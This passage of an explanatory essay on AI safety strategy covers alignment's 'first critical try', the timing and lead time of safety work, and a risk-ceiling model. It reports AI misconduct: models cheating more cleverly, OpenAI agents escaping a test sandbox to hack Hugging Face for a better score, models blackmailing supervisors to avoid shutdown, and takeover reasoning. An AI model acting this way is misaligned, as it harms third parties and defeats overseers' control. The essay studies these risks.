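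Models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures Christiano gave in November 2026. Training can also change a model in ways nobody intended. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* describes a language model that praised dictators and offered malicious advice after the researcher Owain Evans gave it narrow training. A model that kept learning on the job, as Sutskever would like, could also become different from the one its developer tested. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, warned in Globes that constant learning might change SSI's model in unexpected ways.

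Models will presumably be clumsy at deceiving people before they become skilled, so researchers may still be able to practise catching deception in weak ones. Users caught the coding model, and Evans's team quickly noticed the strange behaviour. Developers can also deliberately train a model to deceive and check whether their tests expose it, as OpenAI planned to do in 2023.

Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* also predicts some warning signs, but argues that they could be ambiguous, while companies have strong incentives to release powerful systems quickly. Suppose a company catches its models cheating 100 times in one month and, after retraining them, only five times in the next. The models may have become more honest, or they may have learned not to cheat where the company checks. To tell which, the company needs evidence beyond the models' observed behaviour, such as from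 a reliable way to read their internal reasoning, before the models are dangerous.

### Whether people get a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that alignment is unusually hard because people can't learn from the failure that matters most. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that people would have to solve an unprecedented scientific and engineering problem "on the first critical try", meaning one where failure leaves nobody able to try again. People can switch off a misbehaving chatbot, repair it and start again, but they may not be able to do that with a system that can defeat them. He and Soares made the same case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem*, a briefing on the danger, also calls building superintelligence with the wrong goals "lethally dangerous", but holds that a sufficiently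 aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

A safety method is much more likely to succeed if people can repair it and try again after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of working. The chance of failure is then 30% with one attempt, but only about 3% if people can make up to three. A 30% failure rate that is tolerable in a prototype would be disastrous in a system that nobody can switch off.

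People can still learn from earlier attempts, but Yudkowsky's argument limits how much. They could have survived a mistake with any system they have safely tested, but not with the first one capable of overpowering them. If that system would behave differently once it could win, no test on a weaker system would have shown this. The argument is much stronger when combined with the problem of deceptive good behaviour. If models behave the same way whatever their opportunities, results from weaker systems are a better guide.

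The argument also applies only to failures that leave people unable to respond. Christiano defines an AI takeover as one in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A superintelligence could do a lot of damage without reaching that point. If it crashed the banking system but people could still disconnect it, the harm would be severe, but they would get a second attempt at controlling such a system.

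Critics reply that the last safe failures will closely resemble the first dangerous ones. Christiano made a version of this case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, predicting that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On that view, slightly weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal before any AI changed it extremely fast. People would have years of experience with systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones, and companies would have commercial reasons to make those systems do what customers asked.

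Patel put a similar point to Sutskever. He couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe, instead of using it and fixing what failed. His examples were aircraft and the Linux operating system, and Yann LeCun has often made the same comparison with jet engines. The history supports them, but the failures in these fields left people able to fix what went wrong. After a plane crash kills everyone on board, for example, investigators can still look for the cause. Yudkowsky denies that a superintelligence's early failures would be so limited.

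Gradual progress also has to be slow enough for people to use what they learn, which would be hard if a feedback loop kept accelerating AI research. This seems to be roughly why Christiano's position has changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

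Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI board member put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He called both figures personal judgments. By November he described the risk within three years as high. He cited a benchmark of freelance jobs lasting about ten hours. AI systems now did acceptable work on it about 40% of the time, up from less than 2% a year earlier. In two months he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

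Most of this evidence concerns the speed of progress and doesn't show that the systems are harder to align than Christiano used to think. Speed matters because a gradualist relies on people noticing problems and reacting in time. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies' risk assessment methods are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Someone who expects progress to slow soon, as Sutskever did in 2025, can accept everything else Christiano says and still expect enough time to learn.

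### Withdrawing a system that people depend on

Even people who could switch a system off might decide not to because of competition. Sutskever founded SSI partly to avoid the trade-offs that competition forces on companies, and Evans told BetaKit that companies in a race cut corners on safety. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's warning that people, companies and countries would run risks by not using AI while others used it. For example, two countries might both defend their networks with AI systems and begin to distrust those systems. Each would be safer if both switched them off, but neither would want to do so alone, because the other's system could then attack its undefended network.

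Dependence on AI can grow without any emergency. Sutskever described a future in which everybody has an AI that earns money for them, represents them in politics and sends them a short report, which they read before telling it to carry on. He thought this was precarious because people would no longer take part in their own affairs. After some years, they may not know how to take the work back.

Christiano worries, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, the system or the techniques behind it would probably leak or be stolen. If he is right, a company would need good security, and some confidence in its safety methods, before it trained the system and not just before it released it.

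Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that powerful technologies spread through an economy slowly because organisations must change how they work, and that fields where mistakes are dangerous tend to be especially cautious, which gives people time to see what goes wrong. They also want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means limiting the damage when systems fail and recovering quickly. For example, a hospital that keeps its staff in practice without AI can withdraw a faulty system the day it discovers the fault. Such measures are useful whether superintelligence comes in three years or thirty, and they don't require anyone to solve alignment first.

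This is a good answer to the worry about dependence in the wider economy, where adoption will probably take years. It works less well for AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately. Christiano told BetaKit that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems' work. The companies would then depend on AI sooner than hospitals or banks would, and on more capable models. Slow adoption also doesn't protect organisations from a system that breaks into their computers.

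### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get a better result in the test. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

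People who want control in advance can point to several details of this incident. OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack a real company, and the barrier meant to contain them failed. The victim made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The failure also happened during a safety test, where people who trust gradual correction expect to find problems harmlessly.

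Gradualists can point out that people found out what had happened, studied it and published reports, as they do after an air crash. Christiano told BetaKit that this and similar events had done "very small-scale harms". The agents' task was also to break into computers, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would do the same. A better barrier might have prevented the incident without any progress on alignment.

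Christiano thinks the incident should worry people much more than the damage suggests. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and even took control of the computers running their evaluation. The differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes his prediction that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and will then look for ways to overcome it. An agent pursuing a high score could do this without hating anybody, because if it can work out that people would stop it, interfering with them becomes another way to get the score.

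That reasoning makes the first missing step fairly easy to imagine, since the agents had already treated a security barrier as something to get past. The second step is much bigger. An agent trying to score well on one test has no further use for power once the test ends, whereas taking over would require agents to pursue a goal together for a long time against determined opposition. Nobody knows whether training on longer and broader tasks will produce goals like that. Christiano is careful to say only that people "might see irreversible harms" if developers scaled these behaviours up to very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

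Both sides expected small failures to come before large ones, so the incident itself is weak evidence for either. They disagree about what will follow. If developers can find out why the agents did it and remove the cause, stronger models should stop doing it even when they have a good opportunity and no reason to think anyone is watching. If developers have only taught their agents that this kind of break-in gets noticed, stronger models will also look well behaved, at least until one finds a way in that nobody notices.

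## Whether safety work done years ahead is of use

Somebody can accept that control has to come before superintelligence and still doubt that people can usefully work on it yet. In Bostrom's fable, sparrows struggle to work out how to tame an owl because they have no owl to practice on. Similarly, if researchers guess wrong about how a superintelligence will work, a ten-year head start may help very little.

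### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave this objection its best-known form in early 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that pollution might be killing people there in a few hundred years, but that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

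The comparison combines a claim about the date with a claim about what people can do now. Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He argued that human-level AI needed very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He also said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

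Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Russell also rejected Ng's Mars analogy, because companies and governments already spend huge sums on making AI more capable, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He thought the AI effort was more like a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

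Ng's date now looks less plausible. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Toby Ord, cites Helen Toner's observation that the debate has shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "long timelines" saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years and thought it was too early to work on controlling it, while people with "short timelines" expected it in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start at once. Many of the people known for long timelines now say 10 to 20 years themselves.

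The asteroid analogy is a less convincing answer to Ng's other point, that he didn't know what to do. Astronomers can track an asteroid decades ahead, and engineers know roughly how to deflect one. If they knew only that something dangerous would arrive in 2069, and not whether it was a rock or a cloud of gas, better telescopes would still help, but 30 years spent perfecting a rocket to deflect rocks might be wasted.

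AI researchers in 2015 were in a similar position. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017. Models now do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which is called legible chain of thought. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that this is an extraordinary safety advantage and that it came as a surprise. A safety plan written in 2015 would probably have left it out.

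### When an hour of work is worth most

In July 2014, before Ng's interview, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. He began with the case for waiting, which he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early work may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of the right one. Mainstream researchers might do the same work anyway, or later tools might make it much easier. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

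Several modest doubts can together produce a discount that large. In an invented example, early work has a 50% chance of addressing the right problem, a 40% chance of using an approach that suits the eventual system, and a 50% chance of being something nobody else would have done in time. Multiplied together, these chances leave 10% of the work's value.

Ord weighed nearsightedness against three effects that favour early work. Course setting means changing direction when the current one turns out to be wrong, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining something lasting, such as an education or political influence, which people can use for longer if they get it early. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or persuading others to join. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of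 later work.

He was less sure about a fourth reason to start early, serial depth. Some research has to be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and adding staff cannot speed it up much. But his examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

His advice depended on a distant date. Surveys at the time gave 2040 or 2050 as the median for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years, so he wanted the next decade to go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more direct research later. He made an exception for direct research that would show whether the risk was credible, win the subject academic respect or keep a movement going. The balance changes as the date gets closer:

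| Consideration | System 3 years away | System 15 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | The system will probably resemble today's models, so direct work has a good chance of applying to it | The gap is as long as from 2011 to 2026, and the transformer appeared in the middle of that period |
| Course setting | A six-month review of priorities uses up a sixth of the time | The same review uses a thirtieth and can improve more than 14 years of work |
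| Self-improvement | A student who starts a five-year doctorate finishes too late | The student has ten years left to use it |
| Growth | A researcher spends a year recruiting two people, who train for two years and have no time left to contribute | The same two recruits contribute 24 years of work between them |
| Serial depth | Three year-long steps fit if the first starts now | Fifteen fit, so a late start is easier to survive |

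A planner has to choose without knowing the date. The researcher in the table could also spend the year on direct work. Suppose that work is worth 1 if the system is 15 years away and 10 if it is three years away, because fewer people would then have time to do it. If the two dates are equally likely, direct work is worth 5.5 on average and recruiting is worth 12. If the later date has only a 10% chance, direct work is worth 9.1 and recruiting 2.4. Recruiting is better if the later date has more than about a 30% chance.

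People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive should also disagree about what to do first, but they all have a reason to start now. Ord's forecast favours slower projects. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time. Someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027 should give up most such projects.

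The difficulty of seeing far ahead matters less for work that doesn't depend on how the system is built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A company that doesn't yet know whether it will win the race has more reason to sign such an agreement than one that has already won.

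### Waiting for a fire alarm

In the years when Ng was making his comparison, Yann LeCun accepted that there would be important issues once human-level AI was near, but thought people should discuss them and not yet act, according to a reader's summary in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. This policy works only if people can tell when human-level AI is near. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that they will never agree on this in time.

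Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who put students in a room to fill out a questionnaire and let in smoke. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. He attributes this to a fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

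Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of AGI itself would do this for AI, partly because even the people who build a technology misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. These are two striking cases, not a survey, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was that far off. The cases show that a confident prediction of a distant date is weak evidence that the event is far away, but they don't show that it is close.

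A reader's comment on the essay explains how a forecaster can reason correctly and still give no warning. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, an expert who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year will keep estimating that it is about 20 years away until it arrives.

Milestones don't settle the matter either, because each success may show only that the task was easier than people had thought. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997. An explainer titled *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* adds that AI has since passed other proposed tests, including Go and the Turing test, but most people didn't conclude that AGI was imminent.

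Yudkowsky also suspected that many people who say it is too early to do anything have never seriously tried to think of something to do. He suggested that anyone who plans to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can think of at the time. But he also estimated that a graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field of neural networks could do about five years earlier, which helps the case for waiting. If safety research gets easier at a similar rate, much of today's work will be easy to do later, provided a few years are left and there are people who know what to do with the tools.

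In 2026 many researchers treated particular events as signals. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. METR's November report on Anthropic had a stronger effect. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", and reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds. Hinton planned to repeat Christiano's warnings to a group of government leaders (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*, 2026).

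Others who saw the same evidence were not convinced. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI then published richer data of its own, which showed only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Politicians also reacted unevenly to the Hugging Face attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and one of the bill's sponsors cited the attack. But Sam Altman answered "not really" when reporters asked whether the attack had come up in his meetings in Congress.

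Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held so far, but fear of embarrassment, his explanation for the disagreement, fits 2026 less well, when a Nobel laureate and a member of OpenAI's board are raising the alarm in public. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The remaining dispute is largely about how to interpret the measurements. If Lifland and colleagues are right, researchers who had waited since 2017 for a sign that convinced them personally, and found it in METR's report, might now have about a year left. How much they lost by waiting depends on how useful their work in those nine years would have been.

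### A method that carried over

The clearest success is training from human feedback, the method now used for chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, asked which behaviour was better, and trained a reward model on the choices. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers were using the same basic procedure on large language models, with written answers in place of clips.

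The 2017 team had no chatbot to study, but its work carried over to chatbots because it addressed a problem they share with earlier systems. People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, whether it is a backflip or a polite and useful reply. The team also met a small version of a problem that may keep the work from carrying over to superintelligence. One simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because of this weakness, Christiano expects the method to break down with systems whose work people can't judge.

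The case is also weaker evidence for early work in general than it looks. People remember this method because it worked, and a fair estimate of the odds of success as of 2017 would also have to count the projects that failed. Companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions, so someone would probably have developed a similar method within a few years. Ord's discount partly reflects this kind of possibility. The method also helped turn language models into popular products. If the resulting investment brought superintelligence closer, the method may have reduced the time left for other safety research.

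A research agenda avoids some of this selection, because its authors commit themselves in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, named five problems:

- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted
- scalable oversight
- safe exploration, or avoiding damage while learning by trial and error
- robustness when conditions change

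Reward hacking and scalable oversight are now central concerns, as METR's checks for cheating and the experiments on weak supervisors show. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of the later work on alignment, control and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) to this agenda.

The largest effect of early safety work may have been the growth that Ord had in mind. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety. Those papers are under 3% of the total, but they are still a substantial field. Only about one in eight of the 9,634 authors who wrote solely on safety had published more than one of the papers. Much of the growth may therefore have come from people who did little work on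 safety.

### Mathematics for machines that did not exist

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, instead studied idealised agents. These are mathematical models of a perfectly consistent decision-maker that always chooses the action with the highest expected value. MIRI hoped that any sufficiently capable AI would behave roughly like one, whatever its designers had built it from. Yudkowsky's essay lists the agenda for this research, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, among the work people could already do.

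One of the puzzles concerns an off switch. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if somebody switches it off first, so it gains by disabling the switch. If its designers award 12 points for a shutdown, it gains by provoking one. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to resist a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Researchers can discover this problem without a real machine, and Russell uses it in his article to answer people who say they could just switch a dangerous AI off.

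Critics doubt that such results apply well to language models, which acquire a mixture of habits from text and training and have no explicit score for every outcome. The programme has not produced a training method that companies use as widely as human feedback. MIRI itself had moved its main effort to public warnings and policy by 2024 because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Defenders can point to tests in which models resisted being switched off. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown. The theory would predict this behaviour, but a model trained on many stories about rebellious computers might do the same without reasoning from any goal.

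In hindsight, people may credit the theory with predicting the blackmail, a prediction that appeared first in science fiction, or blame the lack of usable methods on the choice of problem, when the problem may simply be very hard. Human feedback was easier to judge because the systems it suited arrived within five years. The idealised-agent work was about machines much more capable and consistent than today's, and it will become more relevant if models pursue goals more consistently as they improve. Until then, funders deciding whether to pay for more of it have little better evidence than Ng had in 2015.

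## How much lead time safety work needs

Russell's asteroid comparison works because engineers could roughly estimate how long a deflection mission would take to build, but nobody has a comparable estimate for controlling superintelligence. Published figures range from about one to 25 years, and some are estimates of the time that might be available rather than the time the work needs.

### Why the figure is so uncertain

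Researchers don't know how hard it will be to control superintelligence. If present training methods need only better monitoring and testing, a few years of engineering might be enough. If people first need a theory of how AI systems come to have goals, the work could take decades. Past progress doesn't show which is right, because researchers don't know how much of the problem they have solved. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. A company can count the deceptive models its tests catch, but it can't calculate how much catching them lowers the probability of losing control.

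The time needed also depends on how much proof people want. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its system fails seriously in fewer than one in 100 month-long assignments. It needs about 300 assignments without a failure, which take three months if it can run 100 at once. If the limit is one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000, which take two and a half years. Even then, the result would be weak evidence if the system behaves better when it recognises a test.

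A lower safety standard might not save much time. A reader's comment on Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would accept a system that did one decisive piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting that standard, and that lowering the chance to 5% would take only slightly more effort. Someone who thinks today's models are already mostly well behaved would instead expect the last few improvements in reliability to take most of the time.

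### Work that more people can't speed up

Even if researchers knew how many hours of work remained, they couldn't work out the time needed by dividing those hours by the number of people available, because some steps have to be done in order, like the storeys of Ord's skyscraper.

Soares thinks alignment involves a lot of work that must be done in sequence. In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which adding people cannot shorten. Forty people could therefore finish in 25 years, and 4,000 people could not finish sooner.

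He uses the model to argue against researchers who say their work speeds up AI but helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, the chains of work that must be done in sequence can no longer finish in time, even if their research completes all 900 years of the work that can be done in parallel. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2013, that the work of building powerful AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe.

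As a rule of thumb, Soares expects that work close to observing how current systems behave can be done in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. He can imagine a large number of researchers studying the first artificial mind. Theoretical work is more serial. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation in a half-finished theory before anyone is both skilled enough to see its flaws and young enough to replace it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, and asks readers for ways to divide such work among several people.

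Extra people can try more approaches at once. If each approach takes eight years and has a 10% chance of working, 20 independent teams have an 88% chance of at least one success, but they still need eight years.

Several readers of Soares's note disagreed with him. One pointed out that all his examples of serial work come from mathematics or theory, whereas engineering can absorb many more people, as wartime technology programmes showed. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution involves, but that the field could use an enormous number of engineers once somebody works that out. A third thought rough practical methods might be enough without a complete theory, if people could use each aligned AI to help align the next. This would replace one 25-year stretch of serial work with a series of shorter ones, each of which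 would have to finish before the next model arrived.

Estimates of lead time therefore depend heavily on the kind of solution people expect. Most of the safety research described so far consists of experiments and tests on existing models, which count as parallel work under Soares's rule. People who think such work will be enough can reasonably expect more money and staff to speed it up.

Experiments have serial steps too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI research, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments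 at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each one shorter.

Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their number grows. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds that copies of one AI model tend to share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. However, coordination never becomes a limit if tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of researchers grows.

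Trammell writes about research in general and AI research in particular, so his argument applies to capability work as well as safety work. If both are equally serial, adding many researchers gives neither an advantage. Safety work falls behind if it needs new ideas in sequence while companies can reach superintelligence mainly by enlarging systems they already know how to build. One of Soares's readers suspected that this was Soares's real assumption.

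### Checking, adoption and institutions

After a safety method is finished, outsiders will want to check it, and companies must adopt it before it protects anyone. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's records to estimate how much the company's research had sped up, and they were still unsure of the answer. A review of whether a new system is safe would probably be harder. Adoption can take much longer. Five years passed between the 2017 paper on training from human feedback and ChatGPT, although much of that time went into building language models good enough to be worth training that way.

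Institutions may take the longest to develop. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes how far companies are from being able to prove that a given share of their computing power goes to safety. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety relies on best-effort labels from a single week. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors and board oversight but doesn't specify how much computing power safety research should get.

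Some of these tasks can overlap with the research. Suppose a method takes three years to develop, six months to check and another six months to build into a frontier model. If governments train auditors during the first three years, the total is four years. If they wait until the method exists and then take two years to set up an auditing body, the total is six. The final tests can't overlap with the research because they must be run on the system that developers intend to release.

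### How much time people have allowed

| Who | Allowance | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 4 years | The company's goal for solving the main technical problems |
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Extra time that slower development could give safety researchers |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | About 1 year | Time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing |
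| Soares, 2022 | 25 years | The longest chain of serial work in a simplified example |

OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to its goal. The next section describes what happened to the team. Soares chose his figure of 25 years to illustrate an argument, and he says his actual view of the research is more complicated.

The other two figures are estimates of how much time competition might allow. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that slowing the growth of capabilities could allow a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, according to Gan. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, but thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Neither figure shows that a year or two is enough, and the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to think it is. In its example,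 full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a government cap on risk, with outside assessors, lowers this only to about 40% if the country is to stay ahead.

### A worked example

When both the arrival date of superintelligence and the length of the safety work are uncertain, a planner can compare remedies by counting the combinations in which the work finishes after superintelligence arrives. In a hypothetical example, superintelligence arrives in 3, 6 or 15 years, and the safety work takes 1, 4 or 10 years. If the values in each set are equally likely and the two sets are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations.

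| | Work takes 1 year | Work takes 4 years | Work takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrival in 3 years** | In time | Late | Late |
| **Arrival in 6 years** | In time | In time | Late |
| **Arrival in 15 years** | In time | In time | In time |

Safety work finishes too late in three of the nine cases. Delaying superintelligence by three years moves its arrival to 6, 9 or 18 years away, which reduces the late cases to two. Doubling the speed of safety research shortens the work to six months, two years or five years, which reduces the late cases to one, and doing both eliminates them.

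Whether a three-year delay or doubling the speed of safety work helps more depends on how far away superintelligence is. The delay is enough for work that takes up to three years longer than the original time to arrival. Doubling the speed is enough for work that would otherwise take up to twice the time to arrival. These limits are equal if superintelligence is three years away. If it is closer, the delay allows for longer projects, and if it is further away, doubling the speed does.

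| Change to the example | Late with no remedy | Late with a 3-year delay | Late with research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Arrival in 1.5, 2.5 or 15 years | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Only 40% of the work can go faster | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Researchers get only six months' useful work done in the 3-year delay | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The third row shows the effect of serial work. Doubling the speed of 40% of a four-year job still leaves 3.2 years of work, slightly too long if the system arrives in three years. The last row describes a field that can't learn much more until it has the next generation of models to study.

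The result also depends on the assumption that the arrival time and the length of the safety work are independent. If the advances that bring superintelligence early also speed up safety work, so that the 3-year arrival always goes with the 1-year job, the 6-year arrival with the 4-year job and so on, the safety work is never late. If an early arrival always goes with the 10-year job and a late one with the 1-year job, the work is late one time in three, and neither remedy helps.

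### Can a limit on risk and a deadline both hold?

The worked example treats safety as either finished or unfinished, but partial progress might still make a system less dangerous. Gan models this for the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. In his model, one company represents the frontier. Its computing power doubles every six months, and it uses 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Gan takes the length of the period and the risk estimates from the AI Futures Project's example, so his results depend on those judgments.

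A regulator wants to make two promises. The risk of catastrophe in any month must stay below a ceiling, which Gan sets at about 1.6% for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, in case a rival takes the lead. The monthly risk, or hazard, is

*hazard = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)*

- *h* is the monthly danger from running the current model, and it rises with capability.
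- *k·v* is the danger from creating stronger models, where *k* is the danger per unit of capability gained and *v* is the speed at which capability grows.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time it grows by 0.69, the hazard halves.

Safety research adds to this stock at the monthly rate

*dS/dt = a · 0.086 · (½ + ½·√(s ÷ 0.05))*

where *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety and *a* is the productivity of safety research. Gan sets *a* to 1 at the value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that value, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. Extra computing power has diminishing returns. If the company puts everything into safety, which is 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

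With no safety knowledge, merely running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The company therefore needs enough knowledge to halve the danger almost six times, and the fastest it can learn is 0.236 units a month when *a* is 1. This gives a minimum time for the work:

*minimum time = ln(57) ÷ (0.236 · a)*

With *a* at 1, the minimum is about 17 months. The company has 30 months, counting the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay. If *a* is below 0.57, the minimum is longer than 30 months, and the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

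Under this formula, a regulator who misjudges the productivity of research, *a*, by a factor of two makes a larger error than one who sets the ceiling ten times too loosely or too strictly. When *a* is 1, a ceiling ten times stricter adds about 10 months to the minimum, while halving *a* adds about 17.

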